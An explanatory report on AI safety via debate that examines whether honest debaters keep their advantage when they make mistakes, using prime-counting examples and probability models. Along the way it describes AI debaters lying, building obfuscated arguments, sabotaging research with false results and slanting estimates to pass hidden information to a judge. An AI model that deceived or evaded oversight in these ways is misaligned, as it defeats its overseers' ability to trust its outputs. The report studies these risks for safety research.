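# Whether the honest side of an AI debate keeps its advantage when it sometimes makes mistakes

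## How recursive debate works and what counts as an honest mistake

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge decides who won, and both systems are trained on the verdict. In recursive debate, one debater splits its answer into smaller claims, the other disputes one of them, and the two repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* and proved that, in an idealised model, perfect play leads to the right answer. The proof does not cover debaters that make mistakes, and a real AI system that is trying to be honest will sometimes miscount or attack the wrong point.

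### Why people want debate

Developers train current models partly on human ratings. A person compares two outputs, and training pushes the model toward the kind that person preferred. This works only as far as the rater can tell good output from bad. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, compare the situation to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of drafting laws. Robert Moses, who never held elected office, wrote New York statutes in which a few well-placed phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them did not notice. Expert lawyers would have to review all of a model-drafted law before anyone could trust it, and that work would produce only one training example.

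Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version, in which an AI agent carries out a whole social-science project. The agent might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and write up the most surprising one, and even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly. Debate would give the expert an assistant with a strong incentive to find the fault and point it out.

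*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is about an agent that does AI research inside a company and could sabotage that research with false results. The argument only needs debate training to make the agent "mostly honest", and one of its four premises is that the setting tolerates some errors. How much error debate itself tolerates is a separate question that depends on the rules of the debate.

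### One debate, step by step

In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. A debate follows a single line of argument. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob answers that Bali is better. Alice could reply that her companion's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob could reply that an express passport service exists. If Alice changes her recommendation to Hawaii, she loses, because Bob's answer of Bali was good enough to counter Alaska.

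Counting primes is the clearest example of recursive debate. Irving and colleagues use it with enormous ranges, while Barnes and colleagues use a small case, the primes up to 20, of which there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). Alice, the prover, states an answer and splits it into parts, and Bob, the challenger, attacks it.

Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes from 1 to 20. She has to divide her count between the two halves of the range, and she claims five primes from 1 to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The judge checks only that five and four make nine. Since the two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them must be false. Bob knows that the lower half has four primes, so he disputes the five. Alice splits that count into three primes from 1 to 5, which is true, and two from 6 to 10, which is false because 7 is the only one. Bob disputes the two. Alice might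 then claim one prime among 6, 7 and 8 and one among 9 and 10. If Bob disputes the second of these claims, she might name 9 as the prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 times 3, and Bob wins.

If Alice had said eight, with four in each half, Bob would have had no error to attack. Whichever half he chose, she could have defended her count down to a single number and been right about it.

The method saves a lot of work when the range is large. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, more than 10³⁰ of them, the debate takes about 100 rounds, because each round halves the range. The judge does some addition and tests one number. The best direct algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2⁵⁰ steps for the same count.

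The decomposition tree contains all the subclaims that the debaters could reach by splitting claims repeatedly. Its depth, d, is the number of levels, and its width, q, is the number of subclaims at each split. Here d is about 100 and q is 2. The contested path is the one line of subclaims that a given debate examines. The aggregation rule turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim above them. The rule is addition for primes and "all must be true" for many arguments.

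In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine a less tidy example, in which one debater submits a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns a wrong value, the first debater traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one call to a library. The judge then looks up which version of the library is in use, without ever having to understand the whole program.

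### What perfect play guarantees

The prime game works because it has two properties. It is complete, meaning that an honest prover with a true answer can win whatever the challenger does. It is also sound, meaning that a challenger can defeat a false answer whatever the prover does. Soundness depends on the step Bob used at each level. If true subclaims would establish a claim, then a false claim must have at least one false subclaim, which the challenger can dispute next.

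Irving and colleagues state the general result in the language of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H, one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Alone, H can answer only easy questions. If one AI may show it a proof, it can settle questions whose answers are easy to check. With two debaters alternating, Alice wins when

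∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(question, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = true,

that is, when she has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on, after which H finds in her favour. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question, optimal play answers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

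The theorem is about a model, and the hope that debate works in practice rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether this is true in a given setting as an empirical question. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) caution in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the existence of a winning strategy does not mean that a debater can find it. Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system will play optimally, so near-optimal play is what matters. They hope that debaters who play this well would be honest and would only sometimes miss an argument, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

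### Four kinds of slip

A slip is an unintended error by a debater who is trying to be honest. The slip rate, h, is the chance that such a debater gets any one answer or choice wrong.

The completeness proof of Li and colleagues shows how many chances a prover has to slip. To be sure of winning, their honest prover must answer the original question correctly, split every claim on the contested path properly, and answer every subclaim at every split correctly. That makes d splits and d × q answers after the first one. A challenger in the 2018 game makes one choice per level, d in all. The possible slips look like this in the count of primes up to 20:

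| Slip | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a subclaim | Prover | Alice rightly says eight, but gives five for 1–10 and three for 11–20 |
| Bad split | Prover | Alice rightly says eight, but splits the range into 1–10 and 12–20, whose true counts are four and three |
| True subclaim challenged by mistake | Challenger | Alice wrongly says nine, with five and four; Bob disputes the four |
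| False subclaim missed | Challenger | Alice wrongly says nine, with five and four; Bob sees nothing wrong with the five |

The table leaves out a prover who sincerely believes that there are nine primes. Her answer to the debated question is wrong, so the debate works as intended if she loses. The mistakes that threaten the method are those made by a debater defending the correct answer.

In the first row, one miscount makes both of Alice's halves wrong. They have to add up to eight, so counting one prime too many below 10 forces her to count one too few above 10. Bob can now safely dispute either half.

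Bad splits are easy to spot in arithmetic but much harder to spot elsewhere. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano published part of an honest argument for the right answer to a physics puzzle about three icebergs. They noted that the honest side would probably lose if the debate reached one subclaim, because whoever built the argument had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. Fixing this meant rebuilding that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

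In the prime game, the challenger's two mistakes, challenging a true claim and missing a false one, happen together, because Bob must pick one half, and if he picks the true one he passes over the false one. The mistakes can occur separately when the challenger may stay silent. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues tested, debaters could raise as many objections as they liked, or none, and an argument counted as correct if the opponent could show no flaw in it.

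Those rules also had both debaters arguing and both objecting, so an honest debater could make all four slips. Other protocols change the challenger's task. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, the challenger gives probabilities for the subclaims, and a slip is a badly judged probability. Li and colleagues have the challenger draw a subclaim at random, with weights calculated from the structure of the argument. Their challenger doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, whereas the challenger in the 2018 protocol must work it out at every level. This removes most of the challenger's opportunities to slip but none of the prover's.

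### Judge errors and obfuscated arguments

An honest debater can also lose without making a mistake, for instance because the judge gets the last claim wrong. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds right. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. Barnes and Christiano found that the workers they recruited online judged badly, at least partly through inattention, so the researchers began screening them for attentiveness and critical reasoning.

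A few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes. Lechner and colleagues model debate as a learning process in which the debaters see only the judge's verdicts. They construct cases in which the best learner makes d mistakes when every verdict is sound (their d is unrelated to depth), but in which k corrupted verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. This is a worst-case result, and it covers only the judge's errors. Better judges would not prevent losses caused by a debater's own slips, because even a flawless judge will rule against Alice once she has wrongly said that there are five primes below 10.

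The other failure comes from limited computing power. The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation, so Bob can always find the false subclaim. With real debaters, a dishonest prover can build an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know there is a flaw but neither can feasibly find it.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with the factoring of large numbers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the example in recursive form. Let x be the product of two very large random primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can use a fast test to find out that it is not. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into q intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to identify a false one each time the intervals are divided further, he would have to find a factor of x. Nobody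 has published an efficient way to do that for such numbers, and RSA encryption relies on its difficulty. So Bob guesses, almost certainly ends up at an interval that contains no factor, and loses the debate even though he was right that x is not prime.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would defeat debate, since an honest debater might persuade the judge that testing for primality is far easier than factoring. They use it as a simple illustration of a problem from their experiments with human debaters, in which they could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied. Their method also works in pure logic. To defend a false statement F, a debater chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false, so an opponent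 who cannot tell whether A is true cannot tell which claim to attack. If the debater defends each claim in a similar way, then after d rounds there are 2ᵈ claims, only one of which is false.

An obfuscated argument and a challenger's slip can look identical to the judge, because in both cases Bob disputes something true. More care or a second attempt might have prevented a slip, but no feasible amount of care would locate the factor. The error rates also differ. A competent debater slips occasionally, while a challenger who can only guess which of q subclaims is false is wrong with probability 1 − 1/q at each level, which is half the time when q is 2 and nine times in ten when q is 10.

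### The question in exact form

Irving and colleagues suggest running both debaters from the same weights, so that neither can overpower the other. Suppose this works, the judge is reliable, and the flaws can be found. Let T(h) be the chance that an honest prover with a true answer wins while making mistakes at rate h, and F(h) the chance that a prover with a false answer beats an honest challenger who makes mistakes at the same rate. Under perfect play, T(0) = 1 and F(0) = 0. Training rewards whatever wins, so telling the truth is the better strategy for a prover only while T(h) > F(h). Under the same condition, a challenger does better attacking false answers, where it wins with probability 1 − F(h), than true ones, where it wins with probability 1 − T(h). For a tree of given depth and width, at what mistake rate does T(h) fall to F(h), so that the honest side no longer wins more often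 than a liar would?

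## The case that one honest mistake can lose the debate

On the pessimistic view, the honest side keeps its advantage only if its error rate is close to zero, because a debate that reliably catches lies will catch honest mistakes just as reliably. Consider the aggregation rule "all must be true", which Li and colleagues call a classic debate strategy. If a prover states one false subclaim, her opponent can attack it, and under the rules it makes no difference whether she stated it deliberately or by mistake.

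### How a slip reaches the judge

Alice's miscount can also lose her a debate in which her answer is correct. She rightly says that there are eight primes up to 20, but gives five for 1–10 and three for 11–20. Once Bob disputes the five, the debate proceeds exactly as it did when she falsely claimed nine primes, and she loses after telling the judge that 9 is prime.

Debate's soundness relies on every false claim having a false subclaim beneath it. This works against Alice here, because it is true of accidental errors as well as lies. If she gives the true counts for 1–5 and 6–10, they add up to four, which contradicts her earlier answer of five. To keep her total at five, she has to count a number that isn't prime.

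Irving and colleagues noticed this motive in their 2018 paper. They say the advantage of a variant with a new pair of debaters at every step is that the Alice at step 7 would have no reason to defend an "unintentional misstatement" by the Alice at step 2. In the ordinary game, the same Alice speaks throughout, so she does have a reason. But the variant requires the judge to assess statements made in the middle of a debate. This can be hard, just as an amateur who can see who won a game of Go usually can't say which moves were mistakes.

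One reason for the strict rules, Irving and colleagues explain, is that a single line of argument can be enough only if refuting one point wins, however many good points the other side has made. They also showed in an experiment what a liar gains from being able to change its story. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image contained, and they revealed one pixel at a time to a judge that saw nothing else of the image. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could win with whichever wrong digit the judge ended up believing. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. This is a good reason to hold debaters to what they have said, but it means that an honest debater is also held to its mistakes.

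### What three kinds of opponent can exploit

How often a mistake loses the debate depends on how many of the prover's answers her opponent can use. The figures below are original calculations, not results from the debate literature.

Suppose an honest prover is right about the original claim and has to defend it against a dishonest challenger. The tree has q subclaims at each split and d levels. She gets each subclaim wrong with probability h, independently of the others. Suppose also that once a false claim is in dispute, the challenger can follow it down to the judge. If n of her answers are within his reach, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is

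1 − (1 − h)ⁿ,

which is roughly n × h as long as the result is small.

A *random* opponent has no idea where her mistakes are. He picks one subclaim at each level blindly, so only d of her answers ever come into dispute. (If he went on choosing blindly after hitting a false claim, he would often lose the trail, so this figure is on the generous side for him.)

An *observant* opponent recognises a false answer when he sees one. At each level he sees all q of the honest debater's answers before he chooses, so over d levels he has q × d chances to find a mistake.

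A *predictive* opponent knows in advance where the honest debater will make mistakes, including in parts of the tree she hasn't set out yet. He will dispute a true subclaim near the top if doing so leads towards a mistake near the bottom. He can therefore reach a mistake in any of the tree's q + q² + … + qᵈ answers, which is somewhat more than qᵈ.

With four subclaims at each split, six levels and one slip per thousand answers, the results are as follows:

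| Opponent | Answers within reach | Chance of a fatal slip |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6 | 0.6% |
| Observant | 24 | 2.4% |
| Predictive | 5,460 | 99.6% |

So a prover who is right 999 times in 1,000 wins nearly every debate against an observant opponent and almost none against a predictive one. Adding a seventh level widens the gap, because it gives the observant opponent four more answers to examine and the predictive opponent 16,384 more. In the original tree, the prover would have to make no more than about one mistake in 106,000 answers to keep her risk of losing to the predictive opponent below 5%.

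The structure of the problem also matters. In the prime count, one miscount makes the claims about both halves false, so an opponent that picks a half at random always lands on a false claim and is as dangerous as one that notices the mistake.

Some features of debate training would help produce a predictive opponent. Irving and colleagues suggest running both debaters on the same weights and giving each one access to the other's earlier activations, the internal numbers that a neural network computes on the way to an answer. They want this access because it would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, but it could also show a dishonest challenger where an honest prover is unsure. Training also consists of a very large number of debates, so a challenger could learn which kinds of subclaim a particular prover tends to get wrong.

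However, an opponent can only predict mistakes that have a pattern. If a prover makes a mistake because of randomness in how she produces her answers, nobody can know beforehand where it will happen, and her opponent can only watch for it. The risk from prediction therefore depends on how many of her mistakes are habitual. If only one in ten is habitual, the rate of predictable mistakes is 0.01%, and a predictive opponent would still find at least one in 42% of trees of this size.

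### The honest challenger's exposure

When the prover has the false answer, an honest challenger under the 2018 rules makes d choices. If he picks a true subclaim at any of them, the prover can win by telling the truth from then on. The challenger therefore loses with probability 1 − (1 − h)ᵈ, which is 0.6% in the example, the same as the honest prover's risk against a random opponent.

An honest challenger who sometimes makes mistakes is more likely to lose a longer debate. In the 100-level debate over the number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, a challenger who makes the wrong choice 0.1% of the time would lose to a liar in 9.5% of debates. With a 1% error rate, the challenger would lose 63% of them.

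These figures assume that the lying prover can't tell where the challenger will go wrong. But she chooses how to split each claim. If she had 1,000 ways to split the claim at each of six levels and could foresee the challenger's reply to every one, she would have 6,000 chances to find a split that fools him, and she would succeed 99.8% of the time. With an obfuscated argument, she doesn't need to search, because he has to guess at every split. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the chance that a guessing challenger finds the flaw at 1/qᵈ, which in this tree is one in 4,096.

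The two sides' risks can now go into the comparison between T(h), the honest prover's chance of winning, and F(h), the liar's. Assume that the honest prover faces one of the three opponents, and that the liar faces an honest challenger whose mistakes she can't foresee. In the tree with four subclaims and six levels, T(h) falls to F(h) at these slip rates:

- 10.9% if the honest prover faces a random opponent;
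- 5.2% if she faces an observant one;
- just under 0.1% if she faces a predictive one.

At a slip rate of 0.1%, an honest prover would win 0.4% of her debates against an opponent who can predict her mistakes, while a liar would win 0.6% of hers against an honest challenger. Honesty would already be a slightly worse strategy than lying, and the prover would lose almost every debate either way. If the liar could also predict the challenger's mistakes, the honest side would lose its advantage at an even lower slip rate.

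### When the prover writes out the whole argument

In a recursive debate, most of the prover's possible mistakes are never exposed because she never has to write out most of the tree. In another kind of debate, she writes out everything. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed it in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* to address a different problem. The 2018 theorem allows the honest debater unlimited computing power, and they wanted a protocol in which honesty takes little more work than solving the problem.

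It works as follows:

1. Alice writes out every step of her computation or argument, T steps in all.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier steps on which it depends.
3. The judge checks whether that one step follows from those earlier ones. If it does, Alice wins, and if it doesn't, Bob wins.

The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument. The protocol uses cross-examination, in which the judge can question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with one another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem that takes T steps to solve, each honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements however long the argument is. In their model, where debaters follow the protocol without error, the honest side always wins.

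This prevents obfuscated arguments. A liar can't hide a flaw where nobody could feasibly find it, because the flaw is somewhere in a list that Bob has time to work through. But Alice has to produce the list. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that an AI system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Li and colleagues note that if debaters use the method on a whole decomposition tree, a single human judgement is enough, but the debaters' work still grows with qᵈ, which they consider infeasible in most cases.

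The protocol also exposes every slip. The bottom level of the example tree has 4⁶ = 4,096 subclaims. In a written argument with that many steps, an observant opponent sees every step, compared with 24 answers in the recursive debate, so he doesn't need to predict anything. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, at least one is wrong 98.3% of the time. The prover would have to reduce her slip rate to about one in 80,000 to keep the risk of any error below 5%.

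A mistake can lose this debate even if it doesn't affect the conclusion, because the judge checks only whether the disputed step is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The system has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. If it wrongly excludes one study out of 200, the overall finding may hardly change, but that one decision is enough to lose under the rules above. The judge would apply the same check in work where a tiny error is decisive, such as the laws and contracts the paper mentions in which a misplaced comma cost companies or governments millions of dollars.

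Bob, the honest challenger, has a similar problem because he may accuse only one step. Suppose the prover lies in one step, halfway through the 4,096, and Bob reads from the top and accuses the first step that looks wrong to him. If he has a 0.1% chance of mistaking each sound step for a false one, he accuses a sound step 87% of the time. He could do much better by checking a suspicious step again before accusing it, at least if his mistakes are careless ones that a second look would catch.

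None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may credit AI systems with too much power, and they leave it as an open problem whether an approximately correct model of human judgement would be enough.

Their treatment of random human answers shows how demanding the assumption is. People disagree about fuzzy questions, such as whether a study is clearly flawed, so in this version Alice states the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes. Bob can stop the debate at any step, and the judge then polls people and compares the result with her estimate. Alice can make small errors, provided the final outcome isn't too sensitive to them. When the outcome can shift by no more than the largest shift in any single answer, the judge rejects an estimate that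 is off by 1/600 (about 0.17 percentage points) or more.

To stay within that margin, the honest prover simulates each human judgement many times and takes the average. She runs enough simulations to keep the chance of a bad estimate to at most 1/(50T) at each step, or at most 2% over all T steps. With 4,096 steps, the chance at each step must be less than 1 in 200,000, and the paper's formula requires about 56 million simulated judgements per step. Even then, the proof guarantees only that an honest prover wins at least 60% of the time and a liar at most 40%, though repeating the debate can widen the gap.

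The theorem covers a debater whose error rate falls as the argument gets longer, and real debaters may not meet that condition. Averaging removes random error but not bias. If the prover's model of human opinion is off by one percentage point on some question, averaging 56 million simulations will not correct the error, and she will lose if Bob stops the debate there.

### What the argument takes for granted

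The 99.6% figure depends heavily on the slips being independent, which is doubtful. A prover who misunderstands one concept is likely to get many of the subclaims that rely on it wrong, and may get nearly everything else right. Suppose that the 5,460 answers fall into 91 groups of 60, and that each group is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The average slip rate is still 0.1%, but now only 8.7% of trees contain any mistake for a predictive opponent to find. The danger therefore depends just as much on how the mistakes are spread over the tree as on the average slip rate.

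The argument also holds only if the opponent notices the mistake. Two debaters with the same weights may well share the same misconceptions, and a challenger who also believes that 9 is prime will not dispute it. The rules must also require every subclaim to be true, since a claim that requires only most of its subclaims to be true may still hold when one is false.

Lastly, the argument depends on Alice being unable to correct her mistake. When Bob disputes her count of five primes, Alice rechecks the range and may well see that it contains only four. Under the 2018 rules, she loses if she says so. If the rules let her correct the count at that point, she would never have to claim that 9 is prime, but a liar could also ask to correct a false count once it was challenged.

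## The case that the structure still favours the truth

On the optimistic view, honest debaters will lose some debates through mistakes, but equally able liars will lose more, because the rules make lying harder than telling the truth.

### Play that is close to perfect

The 2018 theorem is about a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Irving and colleagues hope that near-optimal debaters, who play close to such an equilibrium, would miss arguments without meaning to mislead anyone. They say behaviour there depends heavily on the judge's instructions, especially on how much credit the judge gives for a better argument compared with pointing out a flaw. They suggest adding randomness to the theoretical model so that researchers could define and analyse approximately optimal play.

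*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* takes as an explicit premise that the system's error rate should be at most ε, a small number, at an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. The reasoning is that good debaters anticipate where each line of argument would lead, so the result on one path is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments.

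Part of this premise is easy to prove. Suppose neither debater can increase its chance of winning by more than ε by changing strategy. An honest debater with a true answer has a perfect strategy that always wins. She must therefore already win at least 1 − ε of her debates, since otherwise switching to that strategy would gain her more than ε. But she can win that often only if she rarely makes mistakes. If any mistake loses the debate and there are 30 levels, she can keep her losses to 5% only if her mistake rate is about 0.17% per level or less. The proof also assumes that she is able to play the perfect strategy.

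An approximate equilibrium does not require both debaters to be honest. A challenger facing a perfect honest prover loses whatever it does, so it has no reason to concede rather than lie.

Li and colleagues prove the stronger result that honest and correct play is a dominant strategy in their own protocol, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. An opponent's mistakes therefore can't make honesty a worse choice. But the proof doesn't cover an honest prover's own mistakes.

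Whether training would teach debaters to play well is a separate problem. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which two opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, although two cooperating debaters could learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

### Why a slip might do little harm

Debaters have few chances to make a mistake if they only have to argue over a few steps, and Irving and colleagues show how to achieve this for an argument that looks irreducibly long. If a conclusion rests on a chain of T steps, the debaters can repeatedly halve the chain, as they did with the range of primes. Alice states the result at each midpoint, and Bob says which half contains an error. They reach a single step after about log₂ T rounds, or 20 rounds for a million steps. At an error rate of 0.1%, a debater will get all 20 rounds right 98% of the time, whereas a written chain of a million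 steps would contain about 1,000 mistakes.

Irving and colleagues point out that the method works only when each step has a definite result. If the steps involve chance, as in a simulation of the weather, a dishonest prover could pick the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable.

A debate that is quick to judge may still give the debaters many chances to make mistakes. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that a judge needs to inspect only about 20 bits when the input is a million bits long. But their main construction is another written-out debate, in which the first debater has to get every step right. The proof doesn't have to account for mistakes because it assumes the debaters are all-powerful.

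An honest prover's slips also do less damage if her opponent misses some of them. If he notices only half, a slip rate of 1% does the damage of a rate of 0.5%, and her chance of surviving 30 levels rises from 74% to 86%. But a blind spot that both debaters share also hides falsehoods that an honest challenger ought to attack. A shared blind spot therefore raises both the honest prover's chance of winning, T(h), and the liar's, F(h), so it doesn't clearly help the truth. It does lasting harm if it recurs in every debate.

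A liar also has to produce a new falsehood at every level, and each one has to fit what it has already said. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with an informal game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. In their example, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until Alice can settle the matter by revealing a single pixel to the judge. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game once the players knew how to play, though they did not test this formally.

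A liar can choose a lie that is easy to defend. In the experiment with handwritten digits, most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, because a 5 could easily pass for an 8 and a 4 for a 9. This was probably because the players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. Otherwise, an honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

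More importantly, a dishonest challenger may not have to defend any falsehood. Once Bob disputes Alice's mistaken count of five primes below 10, he can win by telling the truth. The difficulty of lying may make it harder for him to reach this position, but not to win from it.

### Accidental and deliberate mistakes

A liar puts a falsehood where it will change the answer, while an accidental mistake could fall anywhere. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes the problem of formalising the intuition that "accidental mistakes are better than intentional mistakes". The problem concerns arguments that are mostly robust but have a few fragile points. For example, a debater might have to spell out what a question means before presenting several pieces of evidence, and a mistake in that first step could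 ruin everything that follows.

Suppose, for example, that 5 of an argument's 100 subclaims are fragile in this way. A single randomly placed mistake has a 5% chance of hitting a fragile subclaim, while a saboteur hits one every time. But if the argument holds only when every subclaim is true, all 100 are fragile, and an accidental mistake does as much damage as sabotage. The opponent also chooses which subclaim to dispute, so he can exploit an accidental mistake as deliberately as a planted one.

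Rules that tolerate small mistakes can also let a debater mislead on purpose in small ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the written-out form of debate in which a prover estimates probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. It shows that the prover can slant her estimates slightly, still win, and use the slant to give the judge information about something unrelated to the question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper's partial remedy is to check for discrepancies that persist over many rounds. Random errors would mostly cancel out in such a check, but a deliberate slant would remain, and so would an honest debater's habitual bias.

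### A model in which the liar can slip too

After an honest debater makes a mistake, her opponent still has to play the remaining rounds correctly. The model below, which is original to this report, accounts for this.

At each point in a debate, one side has the winning position, meaning it would win with perfect play from there on. In the simplest case, which side has it depends only on whether the claim in dispute is true. An honest prover with a true answer starts with the winning position. In each round there is a chance h that she states a false subclaim and her opponent disputes it, which gives him the winning position. If he has it, there is a chance l in each round that he gives it back, for example by disputing a true subclaim instead of a false one.

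Let Pₖ be the chance that the honest side has the winning position after k rounds. It can have kept the position or just regained it, so

Pₖ₊₁ = (1 − h)Pₖ + l(1 − Pₖ) = l + (1 − h − l)Pₖ.

If Pₖ equals l/(h + l), it stays the same from one round to the next. If it starts anywhere else, its distance from that value shrinks by a factor of 1 − h − l in every round. The honest side starts at P₀ = 1, a distance of h/(h + l) away, so after d rounds

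P = l/(h + l) + (h/(h + l))(1 − h − l)ᵈ.

With a reliable judge, P is the honest side's chance of winning. For an honest slip rate of 1%, the results are as follows:

| Liar's slip rate (l) | 30 rounds | 100 rounds | Very long debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no way back) | 74% | 37% | 0% |
| 1% | 77% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

When both sides make mistakes equally often, the chance to recover from a mistake adds only three percentage points over 30 rounds. It matters much more in a long debate, where the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of l to h.

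The same formula applies when the prover is lying. The honest challenger starts with the winning position, loses it by disputing a true subclaim, and regains it if the prover makes a mistake in defending that subclaim. If the slip rates are the same in both cases, T(h) = P and F(h) = 1 − P, so the honest side keeps its advantage as long as P is above 50%. P stays above 50% however long the debate is if the liar's slip rate, l, is at least as high as the honest side's, h, and both are below 50%. If the liar never slips and the honest side slips 1% of the time, the advantage disappears at 69 rounds. If the liar slips half as often as the honest side, it disappears at 92.

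For two copies of the same model, equal rates are the natural first guess, because whichever side holds the winning position has the truth on its side in the current dispute. If l were 10%, the challenger would often lose track of which subclaim is false. Such a challenger would probably also miss many of the prover's slips, which would lower h.

Training could also worsen the ratio. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to point out lies because there are none to practise on, and then lose for a while to a debater that has started lying again. In the model, this lack of practice would raise h for honest challengers.

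### Where real debates depart from the model

A second construction by Brown-Cohen and colleagues comes close to the model. The question is whether a network of logic gates outputs 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if either of them is. The debaters work backwards from the output to a single bit that the judge can look up. At each AND gate, the debater arguing for 0 picks an input and says that it is 0. At each OR gate, the debater arguing for 1 picks an input and says that it is 1. A wrong choice hands the winning position to the opponent, and only a wrong choice by the opponent can return it. But the slip rates still aren't constant, because each debater can slip only at every other gate, where it moves, and can't choose wrongly there if both inputs have the value it needs.

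In the cross-examination protocol that Holland and colleagues analyse, by contrast, a challenge ends the debate at once, so a liar who has correctly challenged a bad estimate has no later rounds in which to slip. But errors within the margin carry no penalty, and a liar who lets a bad estimate pass can't return to it.

Obfuscated arguments make the two rates very unequal, because h is 50% for an honest challenger who has to guess between two subclaims. If the prover makes a mistake 1% of the time when defending a true subclaim, the model gives the honest side about a 2% chance of winning after 30 rounds.

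The model also treats h as fixed, although a liar may be able to raise it. Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which lowers the player's expected score but raises the chance of winning. A losing debater could likewise use subtle or misleading arguments to try to confuse the other side. They suggest that the judge could give a score between −1 and 1 instead of just naming a winner, so that a debater would no longer benefit from a gamble that lowers its expected score.

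### Whether bad arguments have rebuttals that debaters can find

An honest debater can recover only by finding a convincing answer to a bad argument. The alignment researchers Abram Demski and Rohin Shah discussed whether such an answer always exists. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski starts by assuming that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of its flaw that a human judge would accept. A bad rebuttal is itself a bad argument, so it has a defeater too.

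Demski proposes scoring each statement separately. A debater gains one point for a convincing rebuttal, loses two if the opponent rebuts it, and loses nothing by conceding. Demski chose a two-point penalty to discourage bad replies. With a one-point penalty, a debater who gained a point from a bad reply would lose only that point if the opponent answered it, and would keep the point if the debate ended first.

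Suppose a rebuttal convinces the judge with probability a, and the opponent then refutes it with probability b. On average, the rebuttal earns a − 2b points, so it is worth making only if a is more than twice b. Demski concludes that lying needs to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. He adds that this has to hold for even the easiest lie, because a debater can choose which lie to tell.

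Shah replied that it isn't enough for bad arguments to have rebuttals. If good arguments also have rebuttals that would convince the judge, the debaters see no difference between honest and dishonest statements, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. The win may go to whoever speaks last. But if an honest line of argument reaches a point with no convincing reply before the debate ends, the honest side makes the last convincing argument, and ordinary win-or-lose scoring is enough.

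Demski conceded that he had not given much of an argument for his scoring rule. He still thought it safer to assume that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing reply to anything, since people may be easy to fool. He hoped that dishonest replies would be harder to find during training than honest ones. Shah agreed that a case for debate could rest on this difference.

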